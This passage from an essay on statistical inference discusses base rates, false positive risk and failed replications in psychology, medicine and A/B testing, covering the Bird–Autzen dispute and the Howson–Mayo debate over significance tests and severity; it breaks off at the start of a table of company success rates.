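Combining the three gives an increase of 0.21% with a p-value of 0.08. None of them is an exact repeat, since the startup's website no longer exists. The SeaWorld test counted clicks on any button, and the Norwegian ones counted clicks on "add to cart". The effect could depend on the button, but a website where it was 55% instead of 0.21% would be unusual.

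The replications don't show that rounded corners do nothing. Even the SeaWorld test had only 39% power to detect an improvement of 0.21%, so three nonsignificant results are about what we would expect from an effect of that size. With the same spread of 1%, the combined result gives about a 96% chance that rounding helps slightly. A nonsignificant result from seven million users is therefore far better evidence of the direction than a significant one from 919 visits, though an improvement of 0.21% may not be worth the work.

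A fourth test, at the wholesaler Metro in Russia, covered 7.4 million users over 16 weeks. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, report that the share of users who added something to their cart fell by 0.07%, with a p-value of 0.83. Adding this test to the other three lowers the combined estimate to roughly 0.18% and the chance that rounding helps to about 94%.

The buttons were one of four popular design changes that the same project tested again. The other three involved faster pages, the field for coupon codes, and a purchase button that stays on the screen as the user scrolls. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports eight replications with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight estimates were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite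 direction. Even with this many users, measuring effects on purchases or revenue would have taken impractically long, so the team measured clicks and additions to the cart instead.

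## How many tested ideas are true in science, and whether that explains failed replications

The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 published psychology experiments. Of the 97 results that were originally significant, only 36% were significant the second time, and the effects were on average half as large. Drug companies had also found low rates of confirmation in laboratory research on cancer and other diseases. Scientists at Amgen could confirm only 6 of 53 prominent findings, and a team at Bayer confirmed about a quarter of the published studies it tried to repeat.

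Many researchers called these failures a replication crisis and blamed careless or dishonest work. The false positive risk suggests a more innocent explanation, that most of the tested ideas were wrong and sound tests still produced significant results for a predictable number of them.

### Sound methods, false ideas

Bird, whose Dr M tested wild ideas, makes this case with a more realistic scientist, Professor S. She is careful, but she works in a new field with little theory to guide her, and only 10% of her hypotheses are true. If she tests 1,000 hypotheses with α at 5% and power at 95%, she can expect significant results for 95 true ones and 45 false ones, so 68% of her significant findings are true. When other scientists repeat the experiments that gave significant results, about a third fail, and she looks like a shoddy researcher although she did nothing wrong.

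Bird argues that most hypotheses in psychology and clinical medicine are false when researchers first test them, and that the usual significance threshold lets 5% of the false ones through. Even well-run studies will therefore produce many false findings, which well-run replications will then fail to confirm. Bird thinks people who are surprised by this are committing the base rate fallacy, and that it leads them to blame the original researchers.

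Nobody disputes the 5%, so the argument depends on whether most hypotheses are false. Bird compares these fields with physics. When physicists went looking for the Higgs boson, it was the last unconfirmed part of the standard model, one of the best-tested theories in science, and most of them expected to find it. In 2012, the year they found it, two large trials tested bapineuzumab, an antibody against the protein plaques that are typical of Alzheimer's disease. The drug could work only if the plaques cause the symptoms, which some researchers doubted, and if an antibody against the plaques could relieve those symptoms. Bird thinks success was a reasonable hope at best.

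Social psychologists often have no underlying theory. One team, inspired by the phrase "thinking outside the box", tested whether people are more creative outside a box-like room than inside it. Bird thinks the idea was legitimate to test, but that nobody should have expected it to be true.

False findings can also lead researchers to more false hypotheses, which Bird calls the "falsity feedback effect". In 2010 a study reported that adopting a powerful pose makes people feel more powerful and take more risks. The hypothesis was based partly on an analogy with a finding that contracting the muscles used in smiling increases enjoyment. The smiling result failed to replicate, and a much larger study of powerful poses later confirmed the feelings of power but not the risk-taking.

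If the replications also have 95% power, about 65% of Professor S's findings will replicate, compared with the 36% in the psychology project that Bird wants to explain. Her rate would fall to 36% only if about 3% of her hypotheses were true, and to Amgen's 6 out of 53 only if about 1 in 180 were. In an article for psychologists, *Failed replications only to be expected*, Bird (2018) calls 10% "a reasonable estimate" of the share of hypotheses that are true. At that base rate, sound studies would fail to replicate about a third of the time, so something else must explain the remaining failures.

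### Whose base rate?

Autzen objects that biomedical hypotheses don't share one base rate. He gives the example of a sexually active, middle-aged gay man in London who tests positive for HIV, on a test that is positive for 97% of people with the virus and 10% of people without it. According to the figures Autzen uses, 2.3 in 1,000 men in the United Kingdom had HIV, and starting from that rate the man has a 2% chance of having the virus. Among gay and bisexual men in London, the rate was 135 in 1,000, which makes the chance 60%.

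This is the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, each with its own base rate, and the answer depends on which group we use. Here the narrower group is clearly better, because it reflects something we know about the man that affects his risk. But narrower groups have less data. Public health agencies count HIV infections, while nobody keeps a register of every hypothesis that scientists test, so as we narrow the group, we run out of data on hypotheses much sooner.

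Ioannidis had suggested different base rates for different kinds of study. Autzen's calculations without bias for randomised trials and exploratory studies used two of these. His full list, with α at 5%, covers four kinds:

| Kind of study | Ioannidis's base rate | Base rate used | Power | Significant results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 80% | 94% |
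| Meta-analysis | 1/4 to 2/3 | 1/4 | 80% | 84% |
| Exploratory study of disease risks | 1/11 | 1/11 | 80% | 62% |
| Search through very many possible links | 1/1,001 | 1/1,001 | 20% | 0.4% |

Autzen uses the top of the range for randomised trials. At the bottom of the range, a base rate of 1/6, only 76% of significant results would be true. Autzen acknowledges that none of these base rates comes from counting, but they show how varied the work called "biomedical research" is.

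Hypotheses tested by meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, have a high base rate because researchers seldom do one unless earlier studies gave them some reason to. The meta-analysis itself can't make a hypothesis more likely to be true. Autzen's example is the use of antibiotics to prevent infections after colon surgery. By 1971, five trials with about 300 patients had already given strong evidence that they work, but a meta-analysis published in 1981 covered 26 trials, the latest from 1980. Anyone testing the idea in the late 1970s was testing something that was very probably true because of the earlier trials, not because of deep theory.

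Bird could reply that he means the average base rate, but that average depends on how common each kind of study is. Suppose a journal's authors run equal numbers of randomised trials and exploratory studies, with the base rates and power that Autzen uses. About 87% of their significant results would be true. If nine in ten of the studies were exploratory, the figure would drop to 71%. Bird doesn't give the proportions, so we can't use his argument to predict a replication rate for medicine as a whole.

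Autzen's other objection is that the simple model leaves out selective reporting. Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, is meant to prevent this. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of treatments meant to reduce cardiovascular disease and death, all funded by the same American institute. Before 2000, when researchers didn't preregister, 57% of 30 trials reported a benefit, compared with 8% of 25 trials after 2000, when they did. Preregistering a trial doesn't change whether the treatment works, so Autzen concludes that the base rate can't be the whole explanation.

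The later trials tested different treatments from the earlier ones, perhaps in patients whose ordinary care had improved, which would leave less room for a new drug to help. These differences seem unlikely to explain a drop from 57% to 8%. But the later trials also support Bird. If they had 80% power and useless treatments appeared beneficial 2.5% of the time, a success rate of 8% means that only about 7% of the treatments worked. With two successes in 25 trials, this estimate is very rough, and a base rate of 30% is possible.

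### Measuring the base rate in psychology

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) asked psychologists to bet on 44 of the Open Science Collaboration's replications while the project was under way. In each of two rounds, about 45 researchers started with $100 each and traded contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated. A contract's price can be read as the traders' estimate of the probability that the study would replicate.

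Two steps convert that price to a base rate. The average price was 55 cents. If the replication has 95% power, and a false finding has a 2.5% chance of coming out significant in the same direction again, that price implies a 57% chance that the original finding is true (0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.025 ≈ 0.55). If the original study had 80% power, its significant result multiplied the odds that the finding was true by 16 (0.80 / 0.05). Dividing the odds of 57 to 43 by 16 gives a base rate of about 8%.

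Dreber and colleagues used each study's power to estimate a median base rate of 8.8%, with individual hypotheses ranging from 0.7% to 66%. After the original significant result, the median chance that a hypothesis was true was 56%. A successful replication raised it to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%.

The market prices were on the right side of 50% for 71% of the 41 studies completed by then, compared with 58% for the average answer in a survey of the same traders taken beforehand. But the traders were too optimistic overall, since only 39% of the studies replicated. If the average price had been 39 cents, the same calculation would have given a base rate of about 4%.

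Anything else that makes replications fail also lowers the base rate this calculation gives. Suppose researchers had turned 10% of their nonsignificant results into findings (u = 0.10 in Ioannidis's formula). The original result would have multiplied the odds by less than 6, and the price of 55 cents would imply a base rate of 19%. Dreber and colleagues add that top journals may prefer surprising findings, in which case the 8.8% describes what those journals publish, not everything psychologists test.

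Johnson, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, reanalysed the 100 replications with a model that treats the results of unpublished studies as missing data. Bird takes his 10% figure for psychology from this analysis. The model accounts for publication bias directly, but it has to infer a large number of unpublished failures from a sample in which nearly every original study reported a significant result.

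Wilson and Wixted (2018), in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect in Cognitive and Social Psychology*, estimated base rates from how often a replication found an effect in the opposite direction to the original. The replication of a false finding is equally likely to point either way, so about half of false findings should change sign. Wilson and Wixted assumed that true findings never do. In social psychology about 25% of the effects changed sign, which implies that half of the significant findings were false. By the odds formula, the base rate was then about 9% if the original studies had 50% power. They found a higher base rate in cognitive psychology, which might explain why its findings replicated more often.

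Small studies can get the sign of a true effect wrong, but the method assumes this never happens. *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates*, a 2026 post on the Replication Index blog, shows that if every effect were real and every study had about 10% power, 25% of the replications would also change sign. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the share of false findings, and the lower limit could be close to zero.

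### The charge of circularity

All three estimates for psychology are near 10%, but their agreement adds little evidence because they all depend on the same replication project. Dreber and colleagues used bets on its outcome, Johnson and colleagues used its results, and Wilson and Wixted used the signs of its effects.

Bird tries to avoid the circular reasoning that Goodman and Greenland had accused Ioannidis of. He accepts that he can't use Ioannidis's conclusion as evidence for his own. He also writes that he can't use repeated tests to find out how many hypotheses are true, because that calculation assumes the model he is defending, so he relies on the contrast between physics and medicine. But the 10% he cites for psychology comes from replications, which makes his main number circular too.

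If we knew the power of the original studies and how selectively researchers reported them, we could calculate a field's base rate from its replication rate and use it to judge the next finding in that field. But we couldn't use that base rate to show that the replications failed because the ideas were false, since calculating it requires us to assume how much small studies and selective reporting contributed to the failures.

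### Measuring it in medicine

The share of false positives can also be estimated without replications. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of papers in five leading medical journals between 2000 and 2010. Using only the significant p-values, they estimated from how strongly these cluster near zero that 14% of the significant results were false positives. Their method resembles Storey's for a batch of tests.

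Jager and Leek's 14% is the share of published significant results that are false. They say they cannot estimate the share of false ideas among all those tested. If power were 80%, though, 14% false findings would correspond to roughly 28% of tested ideas being true.

The method handles selective reporting poorly. Researchers who try 20 outcomes and report only the smallest p-value will produce false findings whose p-values also cluster near zero, and the model will count some of these as true. Like Storey's method, it also distinguishes poorly between small effects and no effect.

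In *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) avoid that second difficulty by estimating the largest share of false findings consistent with the data. For a given win rate, this share is highest if every real effect comes out significant, because all the nonsignificant results then come from useless treatments. If 30% of trials are significant, for example, at most 12% of the significant results are false. Journals publish too few nonsignificant results to count the win rate directly, so Schimmack and Bartoš estimate it from how far the significant results lie beyond the threshold.

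One study took one result from each of about 6,000 abstracts of clinical trials published since 2000. An estimated 13% at most of the significant results were false, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 21%. This implies that about 29% of the trials were significant before journals selected among them and that at least 25% of the treatments had some effect. If the trials had 50% power, the base rate of effective treatments would be about 53%.

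Schimmack and Bartoš also found clear publication bias, which exaggerates the published effects. Their correction assumes that a study's chance of publication is proportional to its power, but editors may not behave that way. "Some effect" also includes effects too small to help a patient.

The base rate for trials in leading journals is at least 25%, far above the figure of about 10% for psychology, as we would expect from Autzen's argument. Trials in those journals usually follow years of earlier work. The laboratory findings that Amgen tried to repeat had no such history, and neither figure should be applied to them.

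Some large studies estimate the share of false findings, but they have to assume a base rate to do so. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, analysed 35,515 psychology papers and estimated that 17.7% of discoveries were false, assuming that half of all hypotheses are true. With the same evidence and a base rate of 10%, the estimate would be about 66%.

### What the replication rate can and can't separate

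In April 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported a much broader project, which tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. With each paper weighted equally, 49% replicated, meaning that the result was significant again with the same pattern. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

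Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but each discipline had only 13 to 58 papers, so the differences could easily be chance. Economics did slightly worse than sociology, though we might expect it to do better if the strength of a field's theory were the main influence. The rate also depends on what counts as success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 measures.

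These replications were large enough to have a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the originally reported size. But the originally reported effects were exaggerated, so the replications could still have been too small to detect the real ones. If every claim were true, and every real effect were two-fifths as large as reported, the typical replication would have only about 45% power.

*On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes* (Wilson and Wixted, 2023) makes a similar point about the 2015 project. It assumes that half of the hypotheses were true, that the original studies had 50% power and that nobody did anything improper. Then 91% of the significant findings would be true, but only 58% would replicate, because the replication teams chose their sample sizes to detect exaggerated effects. If the effects were also slightly weaker under the replicators'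 conditions, 45% would replicate, not far above the actual 36%.

Their assumptions fit the 2026 project much less well. The table compares them with three other sets of assumptions, for replications of that project's typical size. The figures account for the exaggerated effect sizes expected at each level of power.

| Assumptions | Base rate | Power of original studies | Significant findings that are true | Findings that replicate | Tests without a finding, for each finding |
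|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false ideas | 6% | 80% | 51% | 51% | 10 |
| Only true ideas, very small studies | 100% | 17% | 99% | 45% | 5 |
| Wilson and Wixted (2023) | 50% | 50% | 91% | 83% | 3 |
| A mixture, with 10% bias | 25% | 50% | 56% | 52% | 3 |

Three of the four rows come close to the actual 49%, though the share of true findings in them ranges from 51% to 99%. We therefore can't tell from a replication rate alone whether a literature is full of false ideas or of true ideas with exaggerated effects.

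The last column shows that a low base rate can't replace selective publication as an explanation. When Tyner and colleagues collected all the claims in 200 of the papers, 90% were significant. If only 6% of ideas are true, researchers must get about ten failures for every significant result, and nearly all of those failures must go unpublished. Bird is right that leaving out failures doesn't by itself make a published finding false, but a low base rate could produce this literature only if researchers and journals left most results unpublished.

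None of these models predicts how often replications in the 2026 project contradicted the original finding. In about 10% of the papers, the replication was significant in the opposite direction or with an opposing pattern. These made up one in six of the significant replications. If an idea has no effect, its replication should be significant in the opposite direction 2.5% of the time, so even if every claim had been false, there would be only a quarter as many.

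Some of these reversals may come from differences between the original study and its replication, such as the country or the year. They suggest that many of the effects are nonzero but vary, and that sorting hypotheses into true and false is too crude. Gelman had objected to calling the hypotheses "true" or "false" at all in a 2015 blog post about the prediction markets.

Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2020), in *Science is not a signal detection problem*, also reject the division of ideas into true and false. They model effects as a continuous range, mostly small, and conclude that most significant findings in psychology have the right direction but an exaggerated size. The exaggeration is well supported, but the claim about direction looks too optimistic for the social sciences as a whole, because so many replications have found significant effects in the opposite direction.

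### How much the base rate explains

A low base rate of true ideas very probably explains part of why replications fail, because selective reporting alone could hardly make most findings false. If half of the ideas were true and the tests had 80% power, more than half of the findings would still be true, however often researchers turned nonsignificant results into significant ones. The preregistered heart trials also suggest that treatments can fail most of the time even when researchers had good reasons to test them.

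But Bird's claim that high failure rates are consistent with good science is only partly right. It holds for Professor S, a third of whose findings fail. Good science would produce replication rates of 49% or 36% only if the base rate were about 6% or lower, or if the studies were very small, and Bird wouldn't call very small studies high quality. Selective reporting can explain such rates without these extreme assumptions, and the fall from 57% to 8% in the heart trials is a strong reason to think the practice was common.

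No one can attribute a fixed share of failed replications to each cause, because each cause makes the others worse. In the mixture in the table, 52% of findings replicate. Removing the bias would raise this to about 70%, doubling the base rate to 50% would raise it to about 72%, and increasing the power of the original studies from 50% to 80% would raise it to about 65%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the success of one remedy doesn't mean the other causes were unimportant.

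A low base rate isn't a fault in itself. Wilson and Wixted (2018) argue that risky research is neither better nor worse than safe research for advancing knowledge, and Tyner and colleagues write that nobody knows the best replication rate. A field that tested only safe ideas would replicate nearly everything but discover little. Presenting ideas that are unlikely to be true as established facts would be a fault, which is why Bird criticises journals that refuse to publish replications.

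The three remedies also differ in how soon researchers can use them. They can preregister their next study and, if they have the money, recruit more participants. Better hypotheses will take longer in social psychology because they need a theory, which Bird expects to come from a body of reliable findings that the field doesn't yet have.

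## Do significance tests commit the fallacy?

In the examples so far, the tests had their stated error rates, but readers mistook α for the chance that a discovery was false. Nobody in this dispute defends that reading. Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, points out that Neyman himself wrote whole articles and chapters on the contradictions it leads to.

Some philosophers go further and argue that significance testing itself commits the fallacy, so even a researcher who follows its rules and misreads nothing will reach bad conclusions. Colin Howson made this argument in 1997 against a book by Deborah Mayo, a leading philosophical defender of significance testing.

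### Howson's counterexample

Howson, a Bayesian, thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them with Bayes' theorem. In *A Logic of Induction*, Howson (1997) imagines a population in which 999 people in 1,000 have a disease. A test for it comes out negative for every healthy person and for 5% of the ill ones. If the null hypothesis is that a person is healthy, the test never rejects it when it is true and accepts it only 5% of the time when it is false. Both error rates are low, but among 1,000 people, the one healthy person and about 50 ill ones test negative, so 98% of the people who test negative are ill.

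Howson (1997), in *Error Probabilities in Error*, aims a similar example at the rule of inference in Mayo's book, this time with the familiar rare disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, lays out the reasoning in steps, for a randomly chosen person who tests positive on a test that errs 5% of the time in each direction:

1. Anyone who follows classical statistics, the theory of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, should use a hypothesis test to decide whether this person has the disease.
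2. If so, they should conclude that the person has it, because healthy people seldom test positive.
3. The probability that the person has the disease is about 2%.
4. A theory is unsound if its followers should believe something so improbable.
5. Therefore classical statistics is unsound.

Howson blames the ambiguity of the phrase "the probability of accepting a false hypothesis", which can mean either the share of false hypotheses that a test accepts or the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. Tests control the first share, but Howson thinks everyone wants to know the second. He predicted that statisticians would soon see this and give up Neyman and Pearson's logic, but they haven't.

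### What tests are for

Nobody disputes the arithmetic in step 3. Dethier rejects step 1, as Mayo did. Neyman and Pearson designed their tests for cases where nobody knows how often hypotheses of the kind being tested are true. Pearson later recalled that they decided to do without prior information because they could so rarely put sure numbers on it. That frequency is known when the rate of illness is on record and the patient is drawn at random. Fisher wrote that some data allow Bayes' theorem while others call for a significance test. Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, agrees that if a hypothesis has a real frequency, "the error statistician can use it too".

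Howson anticipated this reply and answered that probability theory lets us treat any hypothesis as a random quantity, and that his example meets Mayo's conditions for a good test whether or not she would use a test there. Dethier accepts the first point as mathematics but thinks the second fails. He compares Howson's argument to calling logic unsound because of what its rules do to strings of symbols that aren't sentences. Dethier seems right, because a test with α at 5% rejects at most 5% of true null hypotheses, however rare the disease is.

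Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, denies that a medical test resembles a statistical one. A medical test is about an event, such as whether a particular patient is ill, whereas a statistical hypothesis is about an unknown feature of the process that produced the data, such as the share of people with positive results who are ill. Testing that hypothesis would take a large random sample. In Howson's example we know all those shares from the start, so we deduce the 2% from them and learn nothing from data. Spanos adds that a statistical test's error rates belong to the procedure and depend on the sample size, while a medical test's error rates are built in.

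Spanos's point about sample size is weaker than his others. Once a researcher has fixed the design and the effect to look for, a trial's α and power are as definite as the error rates of a laboratory test kit. Most of Spanos's objections also don't apply to the pharmacologist's 1,000 drugs, because each trial has a proper sample and "this drug does nothing" is a hypothesis about an unknown quantity. The remaining question is whether knowing that 10% of the drugs in the pool work tells us anything about a particular drug.

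Mayo is stricter than her concession suggests, because right after making it she denies that the rate of illness in a population is the right frequency for judging the evidence about one patient. She uses breast screening to explain why. Suppose an abnormal result is practically certain for a woman with cancer and has a 1% chance for a woman with no breast disease, and 1 woman in 2,000 in her age group has cancer. After an abnormal result, the chance of cancer is about 5%.

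Mayo would not conclude that the woman has cancer either, because benign conditions often give abnormal results too. She would conclude that some breast disease is present, since a disease-free woman gets such a result only 1% of the time. She admits that Howson could make the same argument against this weaker conclusion, but answers that his laboratory would be useless. It would report "no disease" to every woman, whatever her result, because that is always the more probable hypothesis.

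A sensible doctor who used base rates wouldn't run a laboratory like that. The abnormal result has raised the chance of cancer about 95-fold, from 0.05% to nearly 5%, and a 5% chance is a good reason for another scan. Mayo's reply refutes a rule of accepting whatever is more probable than not, but it doesn't show that the doctor should ignore the 5%.

### Do readers want something else?

Achinstein (2010), in *Induction and Severe Testing*, admires Mayo's work on evidence but has a subtler complaint. He isn't a traditional Bayesian, but he thinks that evidence for a hypothesis must give a good reason to believe it. *Veridical and Misleading Evidence*, a book chapter that compares theories of evidence, explains this view. In one of his examples, a disease affects 1 person in 10 million, and a test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 1 healthy person in 50,000. The test is far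 better than any in the examples above, yet a person who tests positive has only a 0.4% chance of being ill. Achinstein says that passing such a test is not a good enough reason to believe a hypothesis.

Dethier reconstructs the complaint as an argument with three premises. Error rates differ from the probability that a hypothesis is true, classical tests supply only error rates, and what we care about is the probability that the hypothesis is true. The conclusion is that classical tests don't supply what we care about. The first two premises are plainly correct, but Dethier says the complaint's supporters have hardly argued for the third.

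To show that it needs an argument, he describes John, who holds one ticket in a fair lottery and decides to throw it away if more than 10,000 tickets were sold. If 20,000 were sold, John's belief that he lost is almost certainly true. But he would have thrown the ticket away even if it had won, because his rule doesn't depend on the draw. Many philosophers hold that John doesn't know he lost, since knowledge has to depend on the facts in a way his belief doesn't. This fault shows up in the rule's error rates but not in the high probability that he lost. As a test for losing tickets, the rule identifies every losing ticket but is also certain to discard the winner.

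The lottery shows that a high probability isn't all we want, but we may still want it. Dethier himself calls error rates necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Achinstein could therefore fall back on the claim that the probability of a hypothesis is one of the things we care about, so a significant result on its own leaves out something readers need. That claim is much weaker than Howson's charge of unsoundness and much harder to deny, but Mayo still denies it. She writes that such a probability is "not at all what I want in evaluating a hypothesis", because it may only record how strongly somebody believes the hypothesis.

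### Isaac from Fewready Town

In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat*, Mayo (2013) also argues that base rates are a bigger problem for her opponents than for her. Her example is Isaac, a school student whose case she and Achinstein have debated. Nearly every student who is ready for college would get Isaac's score, but only 5% of unready students would. He comes from Fewready Town, where 1 student in 1,000 is ready, so by the usual arithmetic he has a 2% chance of being ready. A student with the same score from a town where half are ready has a 95% chance. A lower score would have made Isaac's chance smaller still, so nothing he could do on this test would show that he is ready.

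Achinstein accepts that the town's frequency doesn't become Isaac's frequency. He says he is concerned with how strongly we should believe that Isaac is ready, and that the town's frequency settles this before the test.

Dethier finds the example disturbing, because in the United States an address is a good proxy for race, and here it outweighs everything Isaac has shown about himself. But he doubts it will change anyone's mind. People who see statistics as a box of tools may agree that the Bayesian tool suits Isaac's case badly, and will ask how often cases in science resemble his. People who see it as a branch of logic will say that a bad starting probability gives a bad conclusion, as false premises do in any argument. Some Bayesians needn't start from the town's rate, since they allow any starting probability consistent with a person's other beliefs.

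Much of the example's force comes from fairness. A college can have good reasons not to hold a student's address against him even if the address predicts something, but a pharmacologist doesn't owe a drug that fairness. The verdict on Isaac also depends on his taking only one test, which 5% of unready students pass. If he passed a second, equally good test with independent errors, his chance of being ready would rise to 29%. Passing a third such test would raise it to 89%.

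### Drawing hypotheses from an urn

The formula for the false positive risk treats each idea as drawn from a pool in which a certain share work. Mayo and Morey (2017) reject this whole approach in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*. They argue that the resulting figures are irrelevant to judging a test, add to the confusion about significance, and distract people from the evidence.

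Mayo (2016) had already set out the reasoning in detail in *TragiComedy hour*. Suppose that half of the null hypotheses in an urn are true, and somebody randomly draws the hypothesis that two particular drugs are equivalent. The draw had a 50% chance of producing a true hypothesis. Mayo says it doesn't follow that this hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, at least for frequentists, who use "probability" only for long-run frequencies. The drugs are either equivalent or not. She calls it "innocence by association" when a null hypothesis gets credit because few of the others in its urn have been shown false.

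A reader of Mayo's blog objected with a simpler example, an urn of 1,000 balls, 10 of them red, from which he draws one and covers it without looking. He asked whether it is a fallacy to say that the covered ball has a 1% chance of being red. Mayo replied that the draw has a legitimate probability, but that a frequentist can't assign it to the particular hypothesis drawn. Still, anyone who bet on covered balls at those odds would break even over time, and the pharmacologist needs only that long-run frequency. If the pool has been described correctly, about 36% of the drugs with significant results will be useless, however we describe our uncertainty about each one.

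Mayo's other objections don't depend on the meaning of "probability". One is that a hypothesis shouldn't earn credit from the record of its field. If 90% of the ideas in a field are true, a lazy researcher who runs no experiments and announces a random 5% of the ideas as findings will be right about 90% of them, while only 64% of the pharmacologist's findings are true. Mayo worries that scientists in fields where nearly every null hypothesis is false would look good without earning it, while people with daring ideas would look bad. Her example of daring is Stanley Prusiner, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that a protein alone can spread disease. By her account, he had ten years of failed experiments before he transmitted the agent of mad cow disease to chimpanzees, and many biologists thought his idea impossible.

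Thresholds raise the same problem. To keep the risk of a false finding at 5%, the pharmacologist needed a threshold of 0.0047 when 10% of drugs worked and 0.042 when half did. With the same data, a drug with a p-value of 0.01 would fail in the first pool and pass in the second. The threshold can't show us what the trial found about that drug, because it was chosen based on how many of the other drugs work.

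These are good reasons not to grade a test or a researcher by the share of findings that are true. They are weaker reasons to drop the calculation, because its odds version separates the record from the evidence the test adds. For the lazy researcher, power divided by α is 5% divided by 5%, or 1, so the "findings" added no evidence. Mayo also objects that the model reduces every result to significant or not significant, but using the exact p-value avoids that.

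She is right that the terminology is muddled. If we loosen the threshold of an ordinary test, we make fewer Type II errors and more Type I errors. Some recent guides use "Type I error" for the share of significant results that are false. With that definition, the trade-off disappears because more power reduces both numbers. Readers then can't tell which error rate a guide means.

Mayo does accept the urn model for disease screening, airport bag checks and large genetic searches, where people want to control errors across many cases rather than learn how well they have tested one claim.

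### Severity

Mayo proposes judging the test of a single claim by its severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement had the claim been false. Researchers calculate severity after seeing the data, and separately for each claim they might want to make.

Spanos illustrates this with 2,000 randomly chosen newborn babies, of whom 50.3% are boys. The null hypothesis is that boys make up at most 50% of all births. The p-value is 0.39, so the researcher doesn't reject it. But it would be hasty to conclude that the share really is 50% or less, since a share slightly above 50% could easily have produced this sample. Suppose the true share were 51.73%. A sample of 2,000 would then contain more than 50.3% boys about 90% of the time, and more often still if the share were higher. The claim that the share is at most 51.73%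 therefore passes with a severity of 0.90. Weaker claims pass more severely:

| Claim: boys make up at most | Severity |
|---|---|
| 50.1% of births | 0.43 |
| 50.5% | 0.57 |
| 51% | 0.73 |
| 51.73% | 0.90 |
| 52% | 0.94 |
| 53% | 0.99 |

The usual ratio is about 105 boys to 100 girls, or 51.2% boys. The claim that the share is at most 51.2% has a severity of only about 0.79, so a large p-value doesn't let the researcher rule out a normal surplus of boys. Selective reporting also lowers severity, because a researcher who searches until something fits would probably have found a good fit even if the claim were false.

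Spanos then misreads his own result. He says the data are evidence, with a severity of at least 0.90, that the share of boys is 51.73% or more. But 0.90 is the severity of the claim that the share is below 51.73%, and his claim has a severity of 0.10.

Severity can also be misread the way p-values often are. In this example, 51.73% is the upper end of an ordinary one-sided 90% confidence interval. A Bayesian who thought every share equally likely beforehand would say there is a 90% chance that the true share is below 51.73%. A reader could easily mistake a severity of 0.90 for that probability, and would then be assuming, without noticing, that every share was equally likely beforehand.

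### A company with a long record

Science rarely offers a recorded frequency for its hypotheses. Companies that have run thousands of A/B tests come much closer. Take the company from the earlier example, whose changes had true effects with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and its test that showed an improvement of 1.0 points with a standard error of 0.5. Severity and the record give very different answers:

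| Claim about the change | Severity | Chance that it is true, given the record |
|---|---|---|
| It helps | 0.98 | 85% |
| It helps by more than 0.5 points | 0.84 | 18% |
| It helps by more than 1.0 points | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The company can check the last column by repeating, with far more users, its old tests that had the same precision and showed improvements of about 1.0 points. If it has estimated the spread of effects correctly, about 18% of the changes tested will help by more than 0.5 points. A manager who expected every one of them to help that much because the severity was 0.84 would be wrong about four times in five.

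This answers Mayo's complaint about Bayesian probabilities. She wrote that if she could assess how often a Bayesian's judgments are wrong, she could at least begin to scrutinise them, and here she can. She also allowed that judging people by the population they come from might give sensible average losses over many bets. A company that decides on hundreds of changes a year is making many bets and wants good average results, so by her standard it is closer to the bag check than to Isaac. In this case the company should use its record, and it commits the base rate fallacy if it ignores it. The p-value and the standard error are correct either way, so the fault would be the company's.

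Mayo's objections still limit how the company can use its record. The record can't correct a faulty experiment, such as one in which the software counted some purchases twice. The next change also isn't a random draw from the company's changes. If a team built it on three earlier successes, the company's overall average probably understates the change's chance of working, which is the reference class problem again. If the company wants to know whether shorter forms make people buy more, and not just whether to launch this form, it will learn more from several tests that could each prove the idea wrong than from the average record of all its changes.

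Her case is stronger in fields like psychology, where nobody has a record of the base rate. A psychologist who uses an estimated base rate to judge a finding should also show the answer for several other base rates.

More data shrinks the gap between severity and probability. Suppose the company repeats its test with 25 times as many users, which cuts the standard error to 0.1. If the test again shows an improvement of 1.0 points, the claim that the change helps by more than 0.5 points has a severity above 0.999 and, given the record, a probability above 99.9%. Going by the record, though, the company should expect an improvement of about 0.26 points, and the claim's severity and probability would then both be below 0.01.

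## Product experiments: how often changes work and how many wins are false

Companies that run A/B tests on a large scale can count how often their changes succeed, while psychologists and other scientists have to infer this from what journals publish. Kohavi (2024), in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*, writes that Microsoft tested 20,000 treatments a year when he worked there. Many such tests measure the same outcome on the same website, and the company can keep the results of failures as well as successes.

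A company can also use its past experiments to learn how large real effects are. No treatment ever improved Microsoft's main measure by more than 12%. Whenever a treatment seemed to improve it by more than 5%, Kohavi's team searched for a mistake, and nine times out of ten they found one.

### What companies report

Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates from several companies and used them as the base rate in the formula for the false positive risk. They set α at 0.025, because only improvements count as successes:

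| Source | Success rate | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
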